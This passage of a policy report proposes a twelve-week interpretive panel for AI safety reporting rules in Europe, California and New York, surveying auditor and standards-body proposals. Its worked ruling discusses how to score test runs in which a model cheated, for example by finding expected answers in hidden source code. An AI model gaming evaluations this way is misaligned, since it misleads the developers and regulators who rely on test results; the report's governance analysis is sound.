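Europe already performs most of these functions, but through separate procedures. The public can submit questions, and the Commission can publish reasoned answers and bind developers, but no single procedure does all three for a question about what a report must contain. Nobody has to answer such a question by a fixed date or explain publicly why they declined to. When the Interpretations Committee refuses to act, companies at least learn that they must use their own judgement, but a researcher who asks the Service Desk whether a developer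 should have updated its report may get no such guidance.

Nobody in the United States performs the first function for SB 53. A developer can pay a lawyer or an auditor for an opinion, but a reader of its transparency report has no public body to ask.

### The same question in two jurisdictions

The Commission's clarification about new models could mislead if it were applied in California. Suppose a developer gives an existing model several more months of training and it becomes much better at finding software flaws. In Europe it is still the same model, but the developer must continue to assess it and update its report. In California the duty to publish again depends on whether this is a "substantially modified version". A developer that relied on the Commission's answer there could argue that it had no new model and therefore nothing to publish. The answer is harmless in Europe only because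 the duties to assess and update continue, and those duties would not apply under California law.

Some differences are written into the rules, so no interpreter could remove them. For example, the EU presumes that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but that model is below New York's threshold of 10²⁶. Other differences are avoidable. SB 813 calls for the California agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept reports that developers prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. That should reduce duplicated work, but it applies to audits and does not settle what the reporting laws mean.

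A single court can settle European disagreements, even if a ruling takes years. California and New York both use the phrase "substantially modified", but each state's courts may interpret it differently.

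## Whether AI reporting needs a rapid interpretive body, and how one would work

If two developers' models cheat on the same kind of test, the developers can score the cheating differently and publish figures that can't be compared, without either breaking a rule. A rapid interpretive body would publish one answer on how to score such cases, for everyone who reports. There are serious objections to this idea, and in Europe they may be a reason to improve an existing procedure instead of founding a new body.

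### Recurring questions that developers settle alone

Questions about cheating on tests, the choice of harness and the treatment of new tools arise at more than one company and recur with new releases, so an answer written in spring could still help with reports in autumn. At present each developer mostly settles them by itself. Even an honest developer can settle them badly, because the easiest answer is the one it used in its last report.

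Capability thresholds cause similar trouble. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects criticisms of developers' safety frameworks. One is that reasonable people could interpret "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase in OpenAI's early framework, in different ways. The paper also cites a British government recommendation that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. That is a good standard for reporting rules too, but the rules on cheating and on modified versions do not yet meet it.

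*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes a choice for writers of AI standards, who can either revise specific requirements as fast as the technology changes or keep the requirements abstract and give users and auditors little guidance. An interpretive body offers a middle option, in which the rule stays general and the body issues short-lived answers that apply it to current models. This works only if withdrawing an answer is easier than amending the rule, and in accounting it often was not.

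The case for a rapid interpretive body is incomplete because nobody seems to have measured how many of the differences between safety reports come from different readings of a rule, rather than from real differences between models or careless writing. A researcher could take ten recent reports and list every point on which two developers applied the same requirement differently. If the list were short, private advice and better editing might be enough.

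### Proposals for testers, auditors and standard setters

Most recent proposals concern who should test or audit models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, called for an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. The new body would replace outdated tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start". Developers would help write the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

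Developers would initially submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, which also reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power to block a release from its first day.

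Hassabis hoped the body would be running by the end of 2026, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft order to create one had lost momentum. The voluntary White House accord has moved further. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge their compliance. That committee will have to decide what the accord means, so it could become an interpretive body even if no one designed it as one. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

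Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want private auditors to examine developers' safety claims using confidential information. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, would supervise them. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. With that power it could make auditors apply one reading of a rule, which is much of what an interpretive panel would need.

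*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends several private standard setters rather than one. A government commission would license them, audit them periodically and decide whether to renew their licences. Competition might produce better methods than a single body would, but two standard setters could also give opposite answers to the same question. That is tolerable for a test method under development but not for the meaning of a word in a statute.

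Two proposals start with smaller groups. Pistillo suggests that developers first agree on definitions through the Frontier Model Forum, while formal standards bodies work on a fuller text. He points to SERT, an energy-efficiency test for computer servers, which a small consortium developed before it became part of an international standard. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with the government institutes that test models. If the institutes agreed on the steps for a particular evaluation and each country applied them at home, those steps would become a standard.

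Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, judges such groups by responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. She rates a small group of like-minded countries high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy, and a global membership the reverse. An interpretive panel faces the same trade-off. Five specialists could agree in an afternoon on how to score cheating, but few outsiders would have reason to accept their answer unless the rule's owner had approved it.

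### Objections, and what they change in the design

One objection to a panel is that a regulator's staff could do the same work. This objection mostly holds in Europe, where the Commission already writes guidelines, answers queries and meets the signatories of the Code of Practice. The Commission could get most of the benefit of a panel by accepting questions from anyone, publishing its reasoning and setting itself a deadline. The objection is weaker in California, which has no regulator in that position for SB 53.

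Staff guidance can also be used to avoid formal rule-making. In late 2026 President Trump announced that the SEC would make "super intelligence" a mandatory term. According to the Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), the SEC could issue staff guidance and question companies that ignored it, whereas a binding requirement would probably need a formal process that weighs the costs. The subject is trivial, but staff could use the same method to press developers into disclosures that no legislature had required. This would be harder to do unnoticed if a panel had to cite the rule's text for each part of an answer.

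Another objection is that the rules are too new to interpret. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with broad principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and add specific rules over time. The paper assumes the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are still immature. If so, an early ruling might entrench a poor practice just as testers were finding a better one.

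But a general principle raises more questions when it is first applied than an old one does, and under close oversight somebody answers them. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practice is adequate than at writing detailed rules, which suits a body that decides cases. They also assume that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. That may be true, but a reader comparing two reports can't resolve the uncertainty by getting legal advice. Early answers are therefore worth having, provided they expire.

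The small number of frontier developers is a harder problem. The audit firms on FASB's first panel each had many clients, whose interests often conflicted. A developer's employee represents one company, and on many questions everyone will know which competitor a ruling would hurt. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare industry-funded evaluators to credit-rating agencies paid by the companies they rated, a model that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires more public governors than industry governors, but the paper reports concern that public members' conflicts can also shift a board's priorities over time.

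Excluding developers altogether would exclude much of the expertise, which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say has increasingly moved into private companies. The sensible compromise is to let developers submit evidence and argue in public but not vote. The panel would sometimes misunderstand a technical point as a result, but such a mistake is easier to correct than a ruling written by the companies it covers, because a developer that spots the mistake has good reason to complain.

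Rulings can also create thresholds that companies design around, as they did with the 3 per cent test for special-purpose entities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) criticises AI thresholds based only on training compute and stresses the need to update thresholds. A panel can use worked examples instead of new numbers, much as FASB proposes to do for stablecoins. This reduces the problem, but developers may still copy whichever example gets the lightest treatment, so the panel needs to explain each result and check later reports before renewing an answer.

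The last objection is correct. If a new hazard needs a new duty, interpretation cannot supply it. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, an interpreter could not have added groups of agents to the European Code's mandatory risk categories, because that would have been legislating. But if a panel refuses such a question without telling anyone, the hazard remains unaddressed. The panel therefore needs a way to send the question to somebody with the power to act, and to make any delay visible.

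### Comparing the clocks

The table sets several procedures against the seven weeks for which the median leader stayed at the top of Epoch's index.

| Procedure | Time taken | Median tenures |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency ruling after the September 2001 attacks | 17 days | About a third |
| FASB task force, preferred dividends, agenda to recommendation | 75 days | 1.5 |
| European Commission guidelines, start of consultation to publication | 87 days | 1.8 |
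| Hassabis's proposed updates to tests | About 13 weeks | 1.9 |
| IFRS agenda decision, tentative to final | Under six months | Under 4 |
| FASB task force, preferred dividends, agenda to final rule | About 15 months | More than 9 |
| European Code of Practice, longest gap between reviews | Two years | 15 |
| New ISO standard | About three years | 22 |

Pistillo gives the figure for ISO, the international body that publishes many industrial standards. Fort adds that ISO typically revises a standard every five years, although the responsible committee can start earlier.

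These ratios can make the slow procedures look worse than they are. An old question can still matter after the leader changes. If models still cheat on tests in two years, an answer that took 15 months will have been useful for part of that time. The important measures are how long a question stays open and how many reports developers publish before somebody answers it. If four developers each published a major report every four months, about 15 reports would come out during a 15-month wait and about three during a 12-week wait.

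AI reporting could copy the parts of accounting practice that take little time: open submission of questions, a staff paper that sets out the alternatives, a tentative answer with reasons, and published refusals. It could also keep approval by the rule's owner, if the owner has a deadline. The usual 60-day comment period for agenda decisions is longer than the median tenure. FASB now amends the rule for every answer, which would be too slow for AI reporting except when an answer has lasted long enough to deserve a permanent place in the rule. Effective dates a year or more away would also be too slow, though a developer that has to build a new test will need some time.

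### A procedure that takes twelve weeks

The procedure below is original to this report and combines accounting practice with parts of the published proposals. Nobody has tried it, and the time limits are estimates of what a small staff could manage.

| Stage | Days after submission | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | 1 to 7 | Question accepted, or refused with reasons |
| Test of the existing text | 8 to 21 | Staff paper that separates interpretation from gaps in the rule |
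| Provisional answer | By 28 | Published with reasons, examples and dissents |
| Public comment | 29 to 49 | Comments published |
| Ratification | By 84 | Owner of the rule approves, rejects or returns the answer |
| Expiry | One year after ratification | Answer lapses unless the panel and the owner renew it |
| Referral of gaps | From day 21 | Owner replies publicly within 90 days |

Anyone who writes, checks or uses safety reports may submit a question to the panel. They must identify the passage in the rule, describe the facts and give at least two defensible readings. The panel accepts a question if it is likely to affect several reports and the answer could change a reader's conclusions. Otherwise it publishes a short refusal, so developers know they must use their own judgement.

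**The text test.** Staff write the shortest useful answer and put the supporting passage of the rule beside each sentence. They move any sentence without a supporting passage to a list of gaps. A passage may support a sentence only weakly, so the panel also votes on whether the text answers the question, and three-quarters of those voting must agree that it does. On a nine-member panel, three dissenters are enough to send the question to the rule's owner, whereas an IFRS agenda decision can pass by eight votes to six.

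The panel publishes a provisional answer within four weeks. It is not binding, but the enforcer should promise in advance not to penalise a developer for following it in good faith, even if the final answer differs. Without that promise, a cautious company would wait for the final version, and publishing early would achieve little.

After three weeks of comments, five weeks remain for the panel to revise its answer and for the rule's owner to decide whether to ratify it. In Europe the owner would in practice be the Commission, which could adopt the answer as guidance. If the owner misses the deadline, the answer stays provisional and the panel says so publicly. Silence should not count as approval, because the main protection against a small panel changing a rule is that someone outside the panel has read the answer.

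Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions fail, since a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. An interpretation usually lasts longer, but it should also name the changes that would end it early, such as an amendment to the rule or a new kind of test.

If the panel issues 10 new answers a year and renews all the old ones, it handles 10 questions in the first year, 20 in the second and 30 in the third. This growing workload gives the panel a reason to drop weak answers and the owner a reason to move durable ones into the rule at its next review.

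**Referral.** When the text contains no answer, the panel sends the text's owner a description of the gap and some options for closing it. The owner has 90 days to reply publicly, though the reply may be that it needs a year to consult. The panel cannot force a legislature to reply, but it can publish a list of overdue questions. This is a weak remedy, but it saves readers from having to discover each gap separately.

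### A worked ruling on test runs in which the model cheated

Suppose an outside evaluator asks how the European Code requires a developer to report cheating by its model. The developer gave the model 40 long tasks to test whether it could do dangerous work unattended. The model solved 14 honestly, cheated on 10 and failed 16. The developer's threshold is a success rate of 50 per cent with a safety margin of five percentage points, so it must treat a score of 45 per cent or more as crossing the threshold.

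| Treatment of cheating | Calculation | Score | Crosses the threshold, with margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 14 of 40 | 35 per cent | No |
| Left out | 14 of 30 | 47 per cent | Yes |
| As success | 24 of 40 | 60 per cent | Yes |

The panel accepts the question in the first week. It has already come up in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. The answer could also change a reader's conclusion, because in this case it determines whether the developer needs stronger safeguards.

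Staff then test the text. The Code already requires every relevant result, an explanation of the scoring and a safety margin for uncertainty, but it does not specify which of several scores a developer must compare with its threshold. The staff therefore split the question, and the panel publishes this provisional answer to the first part:

1. A developer reports every test run relevant to a risk, including runs in which the model cheated.
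2. It gives the numbers of honest successes, cheated runs and failures, and explains how it scored each group.
3. If it has calculated the result in more than one way, it reports each version that is relevant to the risk.
4. If the way the model cheated is evidence about another risk that the Code covers, such as cyberattacks, the developer considers it under that risk too.
5. When the developer chooses and justifies its safety margin, it takes account of the uncertainty that the cheated runs leave.

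A reader can work out all three scores in the table from the counts in the second point. The third point covers estimates that readers could not calculate for themselves, such as a time horizon. It does not require a developer to produce extra estimates, because the duty is only to report results the developer already has.

The answer also needs to show what counts as cheating. A general definition would be risky, so the panel attaches two examples. A model has cheated if it finds the expected answer in hidden source code, but not if it finds a legitimate solution its testers had not thought of. For cases between these, the developer decides how to classify the run and explains the choice, as its duty to explain its scoring already requires.

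The fifth point is the most doubtful. The Code's safety margin must allow for uncertainty in the tests, and that includes disagreement over a quarter of the runs. But a developer could object that the sentence requires a larger margin. With cheating scored as failure, this model would cross the threshold only if the margin were 15 points or more. The panel can ask why five points are enough, but it cannot set the margin at 15, because the Code lets the developer choose the size as long as it is appropriate.

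Several other additions would be tempting, and the panel must leave them out:

- **"Cheated runs count as failures."** This is short and easy to audit, but the Code does not contain it. It would also let a model score lower by cheating on tasks it could have solved honestly.
- **"Report the counts only if the model cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs."** A developer could add 60 easy tasks on which its model had no reason to cheat. Ten cheated runs in 100 would then fall outside the rule, although the model had behaved exactly as before on the original 40.
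- **"Repeat any test on which the model cheated."** This may be the best scientific practice, but it is a new duty. It also costs time, and the model may find another way to cheat.

In comments, a developer might also point out that a full description of how its model broke into a test would help attackers. Under the second point, the developer would only need to give counts and explain the scoring. The panel could therefore add that the developer may describe the method in general terms in any summary it publishes, and put the technical details in the Model Report so that the AI Office still receives them.

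The Commission ratifies the answer in the twelfth week. The answer lapses a year later, or earlier if the Commission amends the passages on test results. Before renewing it, staff would compare the reports published while it was in force. If developers had begun to relabel cheating as "alternative solutions", the examples would need revising.

The question of which score a developer should compare with its threshold remains unanswered, so it goes to the Commission as a gap. Using the highest score is cautious, but could trigger costly safeguards for a model that can only look up answers. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model can do without cheating, but may hide a dangerous skill. Repeating the affected tasks after closing the loophole gives better evidence but takes longer. The panel can explain these consequences, but it should probably not recommend an option, since it might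 later have to interpret a rule it had campaigned for.

The same ruling would not apply in California. SB 53 requires a summary of the risk assessments in a public transparency report, and a summary need not contain every result or the scoring method. A panel interpreting that law could perhaps conclude that a summary must not mislead, but requiring publication of the three counts would add a new duty. The panel would therefore have to refer most of the question to the legislature, and readers in California would wait longer than the AI Office for the same figures.

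### Who would sit on the panel

A panel of nine could include three specialists in testing models, three people who use safety reports, two experts on hazards such as biological threats and cyberattacks, and one auditor or lawyer. The users might be an insurer, an academic researcher and someone who buys AI systems for a hospital or a public agency. A panel made up only of people who write or check reports would repeat the mistake of FASB's first task force.

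Former employees of developers could serve after a waiting period. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions for auditors, and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. Evaluators need similar treatment because many rely on developers for access. A member who had tested the model that prompted a question would not vote on that question.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would keep industry money out of any process that defines "safe" or "tested", and let companies pay for shared testing equipment instead. Interpretations affect those definitions, so the same restriction should apply to the panel. Governments or independent foundations could fund it. It should cost much less than a body that tests models, since it needs salaries and meeting rooms but very little computing power.

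### Confidential details

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that a body that tests unreleased models would become a major target for espionage, and that some of its findings would be matters of national security. An interpretive panel can avoid most of these problems by asking for less information. For example, to decide whether a report should include runs in which a model cheated, the panel needs to know that the model evaded a test, but does not need the code it used.

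Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest different recipients for different kinds of information. Governments would receive commercially sensitive details of how developers build their models. Governments, independent experts and other developers would receive information on risks and safeguards, though developers would get it only if they contributed information themselves.

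Dividing information by recipient would suit the panel. If a question depended on dangerous details, two members with security clearance could examine them and write an invented case that raised the same issue, which the full panel would then decide. The rule that only contributors receive information suits the panel less well, because every developer has to comply with the reporting rule and so must be able to read the answers, even if it has never shared anything.

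The panel should not base a general ruling on facts it cannot publish even in disguised form. Outsiders could not tell when such a ruling applied, and developers might interpret it however suited them. The regulator should decide cases that depend on such facts privately, for the company concerned, and nobody should treat the decision as a precedent.

### Who would enforce the answers

The panel would not enforce anything. In Europe, when enforcing the Act, the Commission would take into account any answer it had ratified, as it does with its guidelines. A developer could still argue before the Court of Justice that the panel had misread the Act.

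In the United States, the body's answers would have to draw their authority from several weaker sources. The accord's committee could use them when it judges compliance. Auditors could check whether a developer had followed an answer or explained why it had not, and a supervisor like the one Brundage and colleagues propose could discipline auditors who failed to check. State enforcers could announce that they found an answer persuasive, though a judge might disagree.

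*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes another route, using the disclosure rules for securities. These rules already have an experienced enforcer and an established concept of materiality. But materiality under them depends on what matters to investors, and a hazard can be serious for the public while hardly affecting a company's value. The regular reporting duties also apply only to companies that file with the SEC.
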